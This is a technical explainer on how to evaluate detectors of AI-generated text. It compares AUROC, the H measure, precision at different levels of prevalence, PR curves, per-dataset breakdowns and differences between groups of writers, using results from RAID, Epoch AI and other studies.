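The H measure is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. Its default weights are highest where a false flag and a miss are equally bad, a choice Hand admits is arbitrary. This suits text detection badly, because cases where a false flag is at least nine times as bad as a miss get less than 3% of the weight. When false flags are worse, he suggests weights that peak where a false flag is three times as bad, but that raises the share only to about 8%. Users can supply their own weights, but can then compare their results only with others that used the same weights. Unlike AUROC, H also changes with the share of machine text in the test set.

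### The reply to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the inconsistency arises only because Hand assumes everyone uses the best threshold for their costs. They consider that assumption too optimistic, because a user may never have seen the ROC curve, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next.

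They instead imagine picking one document at random and using its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. With all costs equally likely and both classes given equal weight, the expected loss over a large test set is

expected loss = (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

AUROC is consistent in the sense that it applies the same assumptions to every detector. It is a rescaled version of the average balanced accuracy over all thresholds, where balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of human texts not flagged. For the ten documents in the first section, the average balanced accuracy over the 11 possible threshold settings is 0.62, so the loss is 0.38. The formula gives a loss of 0.37 because it is exact only for large samples.

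Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, since a random threshold often fails to separate the two classes. The reply therefore defends AUROC's consistency better than its relevance. Almost anyone who could accuse a student of cheating would consider the harm of a false accusation when choosing a threshold. Mozilla's experience with Binoculars suggests that Flach and colleagues do have a point about best thresholds. They also show that H is closely related to an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and argue that Hand's changes to that measure are no better justified than the original.

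A version of Hand's criticism also applies to the TPR at a fixed FPR. For the three normal detectors with an AUROC of 0.90, tested on equal numbers of human and machine texts, the cost ratio that justifies a threshold at 1% FPR depends on b. The threshold minimises the loss if a false flag is about 7 times as bad as a miss for b = 0.5, and about 13 times for b = 1. For b = 2, the curve has a dent at low FPRs, and no cost ratio makes 1% FPR the best choice. Someone who knew the cost ratio would therefore run the three detectors at different FPRs. But a school whose policy caps false accusations has fixed the FPR rather than the cost ratio, and the cap is the same for every detector it considers.

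## How does the share of machine text change what a flag is worth?

A cap on the FPR limits how many human-written documents a detector flags, but it doesn't determine the precision, which is the share of flagged documents that are machine-written. Precision also depends on the prevalence, the share of machine text among all the documents checked.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays and 100 of them are machine-written. A detector that catches 67% of machine texts at 5% FPR flags 67 of those 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 human essays. Of its 562 flags, 67 are correct, or 12%. If half the essays were machine-written, the same detector at the same threshold would flag 3,350 machine texts and 250 human ones, and 93% of its flags would be correct.

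### The precision formula

Let π be the prevalence, T the TPR and F the FPR. Machine texts that the detector flags make up a share πT of all documents, and human texts that it flags make up a share (1 − π)F. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to Binoculars' rates in the tests by Tufts and colleagues.

| TPR and FPR | Precision at 50% prevalence | at 10% | at 1% |
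|---|---|---|---|
| 58% at 1% FPR | 98% | 87% | 37% |
| 67% at 5% FPR | 93% | 60% | 12% |
| 72% at 10% FPR | 88% | 44% | 7% |

All three thresholds look safe when half the texts are machine-written, as in many test sets, but when only 1% are, most flags are wrong even at the strictest threshold.

These figures are averages over all flagged texts, and flags on texts just above the threshold are much less likely to be correct. Lowering Binoculars' threshold so that its FPR rises from 1% to 5% flags another 9% of the machine texts and another 4% of the human ones. At 10% prevalence, only 20% of those extra flags are correct, compared with 87% of the flags above the stricter threshold.

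The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged text is machine-written are the odds before the check multiplied by T/F. For Binoculars, T/F is 58 at 1% FPR and about 13 at 5%. At 10% prevalence, the odds before the check are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 58 gives odds of 6.4 to 1, which is a probability of 87%.

A user who wants a certain precision can calculate the FPR this requires. For 95% of flags to be correct, the true-positive rate has to be at least 19 times the FPR at 50% prevalence, 171 times at 10% and 1,881 times at 1%. Even a detector that caught every machine text would need an FPR below 0.053% at 1% prevalence. Showing that its FPR was that low would take about 5,600 human texts, with none flagged.

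A small error in the FPR can therefore change precision a lot. At 1% prevalence, Binoculars would have a precision of about 99% with the rates its developers reported (over 90% TPR at 0.01% FPR), but 38% with the rates Mozilla measured (43% at 0.7%). Precision also depends on the kind of writing. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) ran Binoculars on three collections of human writing. It flagged 10% of short stories, 3% of Twitter profiles and almost none of the essays by secondary school students. It caught half of the machine texts in their benchmarks. If it also caught half of the machine-written stories and profiles, and 10% of each were machine-written, its precision would be 36% on stories and 65% on profiles.

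AUROC doesn't change with prevalence, which helps when comparing detectors but is a limitation when deciding whether to use one. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.85 in these tests, and this would be the same whether 93% of its flags were correct or 12%. The TPR at a fixed FPR doesn't depend on prevalence either, but a user can put both rates into the formula with a guess at π to estimate the share of flags that are correct, which isn't possible with an AUROC.

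### Accuracy and F1 on unbalanced test sets

Like accuracy, F1 changes with a test set's mix of texts. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. In terms of the same quantities:

accuracy = πT + (1 − π)(1 − F)

F1 = 2πT ÷ (πT + π + (1 − π)F)

RAID's unattacked part has 509,014 machine texts and 14,971 human ones. Flagging every document would be 97.1% accurate on that mix, while Binoculars, with its TPR of 79.6% at 5% FPR, would be only 80% accurate. Anyone who ranked detectors by ordinary accuracy on the whole collection would therefore place flagging everything above Binoculars. Dugan and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the TPR.

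The next table keeps T at 67% and F at 5% and changes only the mix.

| Share of machine text | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy of flagging everything | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.20 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 81% | 0.78 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.80 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 97.1% (RAID) | 68% | 0.80 | 97% | 0.99 |

As the share of machine text rises, accuracy falls and F1 rises, even though the detector and its threshold stay the same. Above a machine share of about 65%, flagging every text gives a higher F1 than using the detector. *MAGE*'s training set is above that level, at 70.8%.

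When machine text is rare, a detector can be less accurate than flagging nothing. If 1% of documents are machine-written, flagging none of them is 99% accurate, compared with 95% for the detector. A detector is more accurate than flagging nothing only if its precision is above 50%.

### How Stowe and Patil varied the mix

Stowe and Patil tested this effect on real detectors, using samples of 5,000 texts from *MAGE* and varying the share of machine text from 1% to 100%. For every detector, F1 rose steeply at first and then levelled off, as the formula implies. AUROC and the TPR at 1% FPR stayed broadly stable, but the TPR at 1% FPR varied much more than AUROC once machine text dominated. They therefore warn against relying on the TPR at 1% FPR for test sets that are mostly machine text.

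A shortage of human texts is the more likely cause of an unstable TPR at 1% FPR when nearly all the texts are machine-written. A sample of 5,000 that is 99% machine text has only 50 human texts, so the FPR moves in steps of two percentage points. A detector can stay within 1% only by flagging none of them, so the highest-scoring human text sets the threshold. AUROC still averages over 247,500 pairs of human and machine texts. A test set with 10,000 human texts and a million machine texts would have about the same mix, but its TPR at 1% FPR would be steady. At 100% machine text, neither measure can be computed, because there are no human texts to compare with.

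They also ranked 15 versions of six published detectors on seven test sets, from 1 for the best to 15 for the worst, and averaged the ranks:

| Detector | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive, trained on *MAGE* | 3.9 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon-7B | 6.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Binoculars | 7.9 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

DeTeCtive, which compares a text with stored examples, had the best average rank by F1 but was in the lower half by the other two measures. The fixed threshold of 0.5 probably matters more here than class imbalance, to which Stowe and Patil partly attribute such differences. Imbalance can't be the main reason, since at least five of the seven test sets had equal numbers of human and machine texts. According to *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025), two classifiers can have identical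 ROC curves but different accuracies and F1 scores. This happens if their outputs are on different scales, so that 0.5 falls at a different point on the curve.

To remove the effect of the 0.5 threshold, Stowe and Patil also chose a threshold for each detector at which the FPR and the share of missed machine texts should be equal. When those rates are equal, recall is the same as balanced accuracy (also called average recall), so a detector that ranks first on one should rank first on the other. Binoculars ranked first for recall on all seven test sets, but its average rank for balanced accuracy was only 11.7. These results look wrong, and Binoculars was probably flagging nearly everything at the threshold they used.

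Stowe and Patil recommend the TPR at a low FPR for student essays, where machine text may be rare and false accusations are serious. For spam, where machine text is common and false positives matter less, they think F1 may be enough. But F1 is least informative when machine text is common. If 95% of messages were machine-written, a detector that flagged every message would have an F1 of 0.97.

### Precision-recall curves

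An evaluator can also plot precision directly with a precision-recall (PR) curve, which has recall (the TPR) on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. Like the ROC curve, it has one point for each threshold. For the ten documents in the first section, the highest-scoring text is a machine text, so the curve starts at a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. Precision falls to 50% when the detector also flags the human text at 0.90, rises to 80% as it flags the next three machine texts, and ends at 50% when it has flagged everything.

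The area under this curve is often computed as the average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each machine text's score. Here that is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.63) ÷ 5 = 0.77, close to the AUROC of 0.76. With nine copies of every human text, the AUROC would still be 0.76, but the average precision would drop to 0.38.

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, recommended PR curves for data in which positives are rare, because when there are very many negatives, a large increase in false positives barely changes the FPR. A ROC curve can therefore look nearly perfect while most flags are wrong. They also proved that one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if its PR curve is too. The choice of plot can therefore change which detector looks better overall only if the detectors' curves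 cross.

When curves cross, the disagreement between the areas can be extreme. Davis and Goadrich constructed two curves for 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. In the first, over half of the positives rank at the very top and the rest rank poorly. The second is decent throughout but has few positives near the top.

| | AUROC | Area under the PR curve |
|---|---|---|
| First curve | 0.813 | 0.514 |
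| Second curve | 0.875 | 0.038 |

They also warned against joining the points of a precision-recall (PR) curve with straight lines, although that method is correct for a ROC curve. In one example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a PR curve built from a single good point had an area of 0.50 with straight lines and 0.031 with correct interpolation.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the same case to biologists with simulated classifiers. Two of these had the same AUROC of 0.8, but one did much better among the highest scores, and only the area under the precision-recall curve reflected the difference. The weaker one had a threshold with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 16%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, this threshold produced 160 false positives and a precision of about 76%. Increasing the negatives to 10,000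 left the TPR and FPR unchanged but raised the false positives to 1,600 and lowered precision to about 24%.

They found a similar conflict in real data when they re-tested five programs that search for small RNA genes. On a set with 111 genes and 13,444 other candidates, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886) but a PR area of 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest PR area (0.106), with an AUROC of 0.772.

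### Is the area under the PR curve better?

Many researchers concluded from such results that the PR area is the better measure for unbalanced data. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 424 papers that make this claim, 167 of them without citing a source. Of the other 257, 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Researchers often cited arguments for PR curves as if they were arguments for the area under them. A curve shows how a detector performs at many thresholds, but the area reduces this to a single number for ranking detectors.

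They showed what separates the two areas by placing the threshold at each machine text's score in turn and averaging:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

PR area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR ÷ flag rate)

The flag rate is the share of all documents that the detector flags at a given threshold. It is small at high thresholds, so dividing by it gives more weight to false positives among the top scores, whereas AUROC weights all false positives equally.

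In the ranking of the ten documents, for example, two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. The human text at 0.90 is above the machine text at 0.80, and the human text at 0.35 is above the machine text at 0.30. Correcting either pair raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.80. Correcting the upper pair raises the average precision from 0.77 to 0.84, but correcting the lower pair raises it only to 0.79.

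McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR area) should depend on which mistakes matter, and that class imbalance alone is no reason to prefer the PR area. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for uses such as cancer screening, where a miss is worse than a false positive. They recommend the PR area where false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests.

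The condition about fairness is needed because the PR area favours groups in which positives are more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, and the researchers repeatedly chose whichever small random reshuffling of the scores most improved the PR area. The ranking improved in the first group and got worse in the second. When they chose by AUROC instead, the ranking improved in both groups. Their evidence from real data is weaker. On four public datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives and clearer where the shares differed more.

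A school that checks essays meets the first condition for using the PR area but not the second. If machine text is more common in one course than in another, choosing a detector by its PR area would tend to favour accuracy in the course with more machine text, and more honest students in the other course could be wrongly flagged.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues object that a PR area describes one dataset with one mix of positives and negatives. They simulated classifiers on 10,000 cases with 1%, 10% and 50% positives. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same apart from random variation, while its PR area changed drastically. Subtracting the PR area of random scores, or dividing by it, didn't make the results comparable, because the effect of the mix depends on the shape of the curve. For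 users who care about the highest scores, they recommend partial AUROC, which also distinguishes two classifiers like Saito and Rehmsmeier's but doesn't change with the mix.

Their objection is especially strong for text detection, where benchmarks usually contain more machine text than human text. A detector that guesses at random has a PR area equal to the share of machine text, which is 0.97 for RAID's unattacked texts. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives a lower limit on the precision of any ranking. With RAID's mix, even the worst possible detector has at least 96% precision at 80% recall.

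A PR curve is still a good way to show users what to expect, provided it uses their prevalence instead of the benchmark's. An evaluator can draw this curve without a new test set, because the precision formula converts the T and F at each point on the ROC curve into a point on the PR curve for any π.

### Estimating the prevalence

Users seldom know the prevalence, but they can estimate it from the share of documents that the detector flags. This flag rate, q, is made up of correct and false flags:

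q = πT + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives

π = (q − F) ÷ (T − F)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With T = 67% and F = 5%, a university that finds 5.6% of its essays flagged should estimate that about 1% are machine-written. Reporting the flag rate as the rate of cheating would overstate it more than fivefold. When machine text is common, the flag rate understates its share. If half of the essays were machine-written, the detector would flag only 36%.

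Precision is πT/q, the share of all texts that are correctly flagged divided by the share that are flagged. At a flag rate of 5.6%, precision is about 0.01 × 0.67 ÷ 0.056, or 12%.

At low prevalence, the estimate depends heavily on F. If F is taken to be 5% but the true FPR is 6%, a university with no machine text would estimate a prevalence of 1.6%. A stricter threshold can still leave the estimate imprecise. Suppose T is 58%, the detector flagged five of 500 human texts in testing, and it now flags 1.57% of a university's essays. Taking F to be 1% gives a prevalence of 1%, but the true FPR could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the prevalence could be between zero and about 2.2%.

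The TPR matters more at higher prevalence, and it may fall when students switch to a newer model. If 10% of essays were machine-written and the detector caught only 40% of them, with the FPR still at 5%, it would flag 8.5% of all essays. A university that still assumed a TPR of 67% would estimate the prevalence at 5.6%, little more than half the true figure.

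## What does an average over datasets hide?

Most detection papers test each detector on several datasets and report an average. The average can look good even if the detector fails on one dataset or needs a different threshold for each.

### Three ways to combine datasets

Researchers combine results from several datasets in three main ways:

- they compute an AUROC for each dataset and take the mean
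- they pool all the texts and compute one AUROC
- they set one threshold for all the texts and measure the TPR there

The results can be very different. Suppose there are two kinds of text, with equal numbers of human and machine texts in each. In the first, every human text scores 0 and every machine text scores 1. In the second, every human text scores 2 and every machine text scores 3.

Within each kind, the detector scores every machine text above every human text, so the mean AUROC is 1.0. In the pooled data, machine texts of the first kind score below human texts of the second kind. These pairs make up a quarter of all machine-human pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. A shared threshold of 3 flags no human text but catches only the machine texts of the second kind, which are half of all machine texts. Lowering the threshold to 1 catches every machine text but also flags every human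 text of the second kind.

In general, let mᵢ be the share of all machine texts that come from dataset i, and hⱼ the share of all human texts that come from dataset j. Let Aᵢⱼ be the chance that a machine text from dataset i scores above a human text from dataset j. Then

pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢ × hⱼ × Aᵢⱼ

The mean AUROC uses only the terms in which i and j are the same dataset. With eight datasets of equal size, it leaves out seven in eight of the pooled pairs, because they contain texts from different datasets. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, for example, averages AUROC equally over nine combinations of dataset and generator. Binoculars averaged 97.6% there on unaltered text, but a user can't tell from that figure whether one threshold would work for all nine.

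Pooling the datasets instead can reward a detector for recognising which dataset a text comes from. Suppose all the texts are news or poems, and 90% of the machine texts are news while 90% of the human texts are poems. A detector that scores all news above all poems, and otherwise guesses, has an AUROC of 0.5 on each kind of text but a pooled AUROC of 0.90.

The two kinds of AUROC can differ in this way only if the datasets contain different human texts. When several generators' texts are compared with the same human texts, the pooled AUROC is the average of the generators' AUROCs, weighted by how much text each one produced. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports both a pooled and a generator-balanced AUROC. Within each group of images, the two differ only in how much weight each generator gets.

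### Does one threshold work for every kind of text?

Dugan and colleagues kept RAID's separate thresholds for each kind of text in their 2025 competition. With separate thresholds, the detector in the invented example would have a TPR of 100%.

It also gives every kind of text the same FPR by construction, so the main results can't show whether some writers would face more false accusations than others. RADAR's thresholds in RAID suggest they would. With a single threshold of 0.5, RADAR flagged 3.48% of all human texts. But its thresholds for 5% FPR were above 0.5 for film reviews and Reddit posts, so at 0.5 it must have flagged at least 5% of each. It flagged at most 5% of each of the other six kinds.

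Other trained detectors had similar problems. The RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers needed a threshold of 0.007 for paper abstracts and 0.998 for recipes. Binoculars' thresholds were much closer together, but its scores also lie in a narrow band (at a threshold of 0.25 it flagged only 0.07% of human texts), so a small change in the threshold can noticeably change its FPR.

*SENTRA* (2025), which introduces a trained detector, describes choosing a threshold as "a challenging and critical problem" in practice but mostly separate from the quality of the classifier, so it reports AUROC in its main text. Its developers found it useful to set the threshold on web pages that were collected before GPT-2's release and so were almost certainly written by people. Separating the threshold from the classifier's quality is reasonable for a teacher who always sets the same kind of essay and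 can calibrate on old ones. It is harder to defend for a website that receives every kind of text, because choosing a better single threshold can't fix a detector whose scores shift from one kind to another.

*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a case where the threshold seems to be the only problem. A RoBERTa classifier had an AUROC of 0.995 on text from outside its training domain, but error rates in the study varied enormously at the default threshold of 0.5. An AUROC that high guarantees a TPR of at least 90% at 5% FPR, but only with the right threshold. The paper treats performance with a threshold tuned on the test texts as an upper bound, and suggests setting the threshold on held-out texts of the kind the detector was trained on. A user could do this, though the threshold may not suit the new texts.

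*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) uses this stricter test. It sets one threshold per detector on held-out texts from the training collection, applies it unchanged to two other collections, and breaks down the results for one of those two by domain and generator. But the threshold is chosen to maximise balanced accuracy (equivalently, Youden's J), so the test doesn't limit the false-positive rate.

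A detector with a decent AUROC can also perform poorly at a fixed threshold. In *REALIS*, the image detector LASTED had a pooled AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of generated images, because it scored nearly all images, real or generated, below the threshold.

### RAID's results by generator and kind of text

RAID sets a separate threshold for each kind of text, but its averages still hide very uneven results. The figures below are TPRs at 5% FPR on unaltered machine text.

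| Detector | Average | Best generator | Worst generator | Worst kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 99.1% (GPT-2) | 58.1% (MPT) | 75.1% (poems) |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 99.6% (ChatGPT) | 45.2% (MPT) | 76.6% (recipes) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6% | 96.1% (ChatGPT) | 45.3% (MPT) | 63.4% (poems) |
| Winston | 71.0% | 99.6% (ChatGPT) | 24.8% (MPT) | 54.9% (Wikipedia) |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 88.6% (GPT-3) | 51.4% (Cohere) | 14.1% (film reviews) |
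| GPTZero | 66.5% | 99.4% (ChatGPT) | 24.8% (MPT) | 57.0% (Reddit) |
| RoBERTa large (trained on GPT-2) | 56.7% | 96.3% (GPT-2) | 33.8% (GPT-4) | 24.4% (poems) |

Winston and RADAR have almost the same average but fail on different kinds of text. Winston does badly on text from the version of MPT that was not tuned for conversation. RADAR does badly on film reviews, catching 0.4% of ChatGPT's and 0.7% of GPT-4's, compared with 99.9% of the news articles by each model.

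RAID set a separate threshold for reviews, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain RADAR's failure on them. At that threshold, RADAR flagged 5% of human reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's, which is worse than flagging reviews at random. Dugan and colleagues see such results as part of a general pattern in which detectors do better on the kinds of text and the generators they were trained on. The RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output fits this pattern well, since it did best on GPT-2 and worst on GPT-4.

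### Decoding settings

Binoculars' results look steady across kinds of text, ranging from 76.6% to 83.7%. They vary much more by decoding setting, the rule a model uses to choose its next token. On news, Binoculars caught 100% of GPT-4's texts when GPT-4 always chose the most probable token, but only 0.1% of Mistral's when Mistral drew tokens at random with a repetition penalty.

That comparison changes the generator as well as the decoding setting. The results for three open models without conversational tuning (GPT-2, Mistral and MPT), over all kinds of text, show how much the setting matters by itself:

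| Binoculars' TPR at 5% FPR | No repetition penalty | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 99.9% | 62.3% |
| Random draw | 72.4% | 0.6% |

The penalty makes a model favour less predictable words, and Binoculars identifies machine text by its predictability. Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, which also rely on a language model's probabilities, detected 0.6% and 0.5% of machine text in the last setting.

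Dugan and colleagues could apply the penalty only to the six open generators, so RAID has four texts from each of these for every human text, but only two from each of the other five. RAID's average of 79.6% for Binoculars weights every text equally, which gives each open generator twice the weight of ChatGPT or GPT-4. If all 11 generators had equal weight, the average would be 83.4%.

The ranking of the two best detectors also depends on this mix. Of the 34 machine texts that RAID has for each human text, 12 use the penalty. Separating them gives roughly the following averages:

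| Detector | All machine texts | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 94.4% | 52.5% |

Originality's lead comes entirely from the texts with a repetition penalty. On these results, it might well be preferable for finding spam from open models, but there is little reason to prefer it for detecting students' use of an ordinary chatbot.

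### Commercial detectors in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality) on text from much newer models than RAID's. It used the detector versions available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 pre-2022 passages of about 500 words each by 99 well-known authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages per author. For the first, the model received five of the author's real passages and had to write a new piece in the same style. For the second, it received only a short prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. This gave 297 machine passages of each type.

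With the short prompts, the detectors missed almost nothing. Pangram missed none of the 297 passages, Originality one and GPTZero two. The imitations were harder:

| Detector | Imitations missed | Blogs | Fiction | Scientific writing | Human passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% | 0 of 495 |
| GPTZero | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% | 0 of 495 |
| Originality | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% | 19 of 495 |

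Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, but averaging that with its lower miss rate on the short prompts would give 5%. The 10% is also an average, and it hides a much higher miss rate on Gemini's scientific writing, where Pangram missed 16 of 33 passages. That sample is small (the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 66%), but all three detectors performed worst on scientific writing.

Originality's FPR of 4% is also an average over very different groups. Originality flagged 16 of the 165 human fiction passages, or 10%, but only two blog passages and one scientific passage. It also missed fewer imitations in fiction than in any other genre. Both results would make sense if fiction, whoever wrote it, tends to score higher than scientific writing and Originality uses the same threshold for both, but we can't be sure without the scores. The 16 passages could also come from as few as four authors,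 since each author contributed five.

Epoch AI used each product's own verdict and did not set the FPR, which makes some comparisons unreliable. But Pangram caught more of the imitations than Originality while flagging fewer human passages, so its lead can't be explained by a threshold that flags text more readily. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict from Pangram or GPTZero as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the miss rate on imitations to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero.

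With no false positives in 495 passages, the upper bound on the FPR would normally be about 0.6%. But passages by the same author aren't independent. In the worst case, the sample is only as informative as 99 independent passages, and the bound rises to about 3%. The authors were also all accomplished writers, so the results don't show how often these products would flag writing by schoolchildren or people using a second language.

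### Human writing that a benchmark left out

Stowe and Patil looked for false positives in three collections that aren't part of the usual benchmarks: 1,630 short stories, 5,000 essays by students aged 11 to 17, and 5,000 Twitter profiles, each made by joining one user's posts. The last column of the table below gives the share of machine texts each detector caught in their combined benchmarks.

| Detector | Stories flagged | Essays flagged | Profiles flagged | Machine texts caught |
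|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 10% | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 15% | 15% | 17% | 61% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon-7B | 25% | 17% | 4% | 63% |
| DeTeCtive, trained on *MAGE* | 42% | 12% | 68% | 83% |
| RADAR | 82% | 32% | 100% | 66% |
| RoBERTa, trained on HC3 Plus | 47% | 31% | 0% | 83% |
| RoBERTa, trained on RAID | 68% | 96% | 85% | 91% |

The two versions of Fast-DetectGPT flagged about the same share of human texts on average, 16% and 15%. The version using GPT-Neo flagged almost the same share of each of the three groups. The version using Falcon-7B flagged stories at about six times the rate of profiles.

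DeTeCtive, which had the best average rank by F1 in the same study, flagged more than two thirds of the Twitter profiles. No detector that Stowe and Patil tested, including those they trained, caught more than 80% of machine texts with an average FPR below 20%. The profiles were a hard test, with a mean length of only 26 words, but the student essays are the kind of text many people want to check.

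The RoBERTa classifier trained on RAID flagged 96% of the essays, perhaps because its training data included so little human writing. RAID is large, but the classifier was trained on a random sample of only 10,000 texts from it, and 97% of RAID is machine text. If the sample kept that mix, it contained fewer than 300 human texts.

AUROC also varied widely across their benchmarks. Binoculars averaged 0.79 over seven test sets, with scores ranging from 0.60 to 0.99. DeTeCtive had the same average, but its lowest score was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Binoculars' 0.60 was the highest minimum of any public detector they tested.

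### Differences between groups of writers

An overall FPR is the average of the groups' FPRs, weighted by each group's share of the human-written texts. If 10% of a university's students write in a second language, an overall rate of 5% could mean 32% for them and 2% for everyone else.

Early evidence for the gap came from Liang and colleagues' 2023 paper, *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, which reported that the detectors of the time treated these writers unfairly. RAID supports this only indirectly, because Dugan and colleagues sorted its human texts by type, not by the writer's first language.

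*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) compared detectors' accuracy across groups of writers. It used essays by 2,569 people from a collection of English writing in Asia, each of whom had written about a smoking ban in restaurants and about part-time jobs. Twelve language models wrote matching essays in the role of someone with the same sex, field of study, proficiency and language background. The study set each detector's threshold for an overall FPR of 5% and, when comparing groups on one attribute, adjusted for the others.

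Binoculars was 94.8% accurate for people who had learned English as a foreign language, 93.4% for those who used it as a second language, and 89.8% for native speakers. Most other detectors were also less accurate for native speakers than for foreign-language learners. Li and Wan found an effect of proficiency for every detector, but no significant effect of sex.

Binoculars' lower accuracy for native speakers is more plausibly due to missed machine essays than to false accusations. Li and Wan's accuracy covers human and machine essays together, and there are 12 machine essays for every human one. A difference in FPR alone would have to be about 65 percentage points to explain the gap, whereas a miss rate about five percentage points higher on essays that a model wrote as a native speaker would be enough.

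Their results therefore show that a writer's background can affect detection, but not which group is flagged more often. Determining that requires the FPR for each group, and the sample has only 146 essays from 73 native speakers. If a detector flagged seven of those essays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The same 73 people also make up the whole native category for both proficiency and language background, so no adjustment can separate the two effects for them.

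The early findings may not describe current detectors, and Epoch AI found low FPRs for two commercial products on polished prose. But the concern was about second-language writing, so anyone who wants to use a detector on second-language writers should still measure its FPR on their writing.

### Reporting more than the mean

The simplest remedy is a table with one row per dataset. A benchmark with too many rows can print the worst result beside the mean, as in this selection from the 2025 competition on RAID:

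| Detector | Mean TPR at 5% FPR | Standard deviation across kinds of text | Worst kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 99.3% | 0.4 | 98.5% (Reddit) |
| ALERT v1.1 | 91.8% | 9.4 | 75.7% (Reddit) |
| DistilBERT-NITS | 90.5% | 2.9 | 85.9% (reviews) |
| Binoculars | 79.0% | 2.4 | 76.0% (abstracts) |
| RADAR | 65.6% | 25.7 | 6.3% (reviews) |
| Adv. CDMGTD | 3.2% | 1.6 | 1.7% (poems) |

ALERT's mean is nearly 13 points above Binoculars', but its worst result is no better. The competition reported the standard deviation as a measure of robustness, but a detector that fails on every dataset can also have a low standard deviation, as the last entry in the table does.

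The worst result depends on how finely the benchmark divides its texts. In RAID, Binoculars' worst result is 76.6% when texts are grouped by kind, 45.2% when they are grouped by generator, and 0.1% for news texts from one generator at one setting. Small groups also produce extreme results by chance, so a table should give the number of human and machine texts behind each figure.

A table of this kind still doesn't show what happens when all the datasets share one threshold. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation by the developers of a detector for attacks on language models, checks this. The developers choose one threshold for all their data at a target FPR of 1%, then work out which threshold each source would have needed for the same FPR. If a source's own threshold is far from the shared one, the shared one is wrong for that source.

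The distance between thresholds is hard to interpret because detectors use different scales. Each group's FPR at the shared threshold is easier to interpret, and Cui and colleagues reported it for each section of their website.

If those rates are very unequal, separate thresholds for different kinds of text can help, since a user can usually tell a recipe from a review. Separate thresholds for groups of writers are harder to justify, because a school would have to ask students about their first language and judge them by different standards. The alternative is to raise the shared threshold until every group's FPR is within the cap, but the detector then catches less machine text. In the example with scores from 0 to 3, it would miss every machine text of the first kind.

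## What do ROC curves show when a detector is attacked?

An attack is an edit that changes a detector's score, usually to make machine text pass as human. Most tests apply attacks only to machine texts and compare the results with unedited human texts. But people also paraphrase, translate and reformat their own writing, which can change the scores of human texts too.

### How a shift in scores bends the curve

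If an edit lowers the scores of machine-written text but doesn't change those of human text, the TPR at each threshold falls and the FPR stays the same, so each threshold's point on the ROC plot moves straight down. If the edit also changes the human scores, the points move sideways too.

In the normal model with equal spreads, the ROC curve depends only on g, the gap between the average machine and human scores, measured in standard deviations. The table shows what happens as an attack reduces g.

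| Gap g | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 44% | 20% | 6% |
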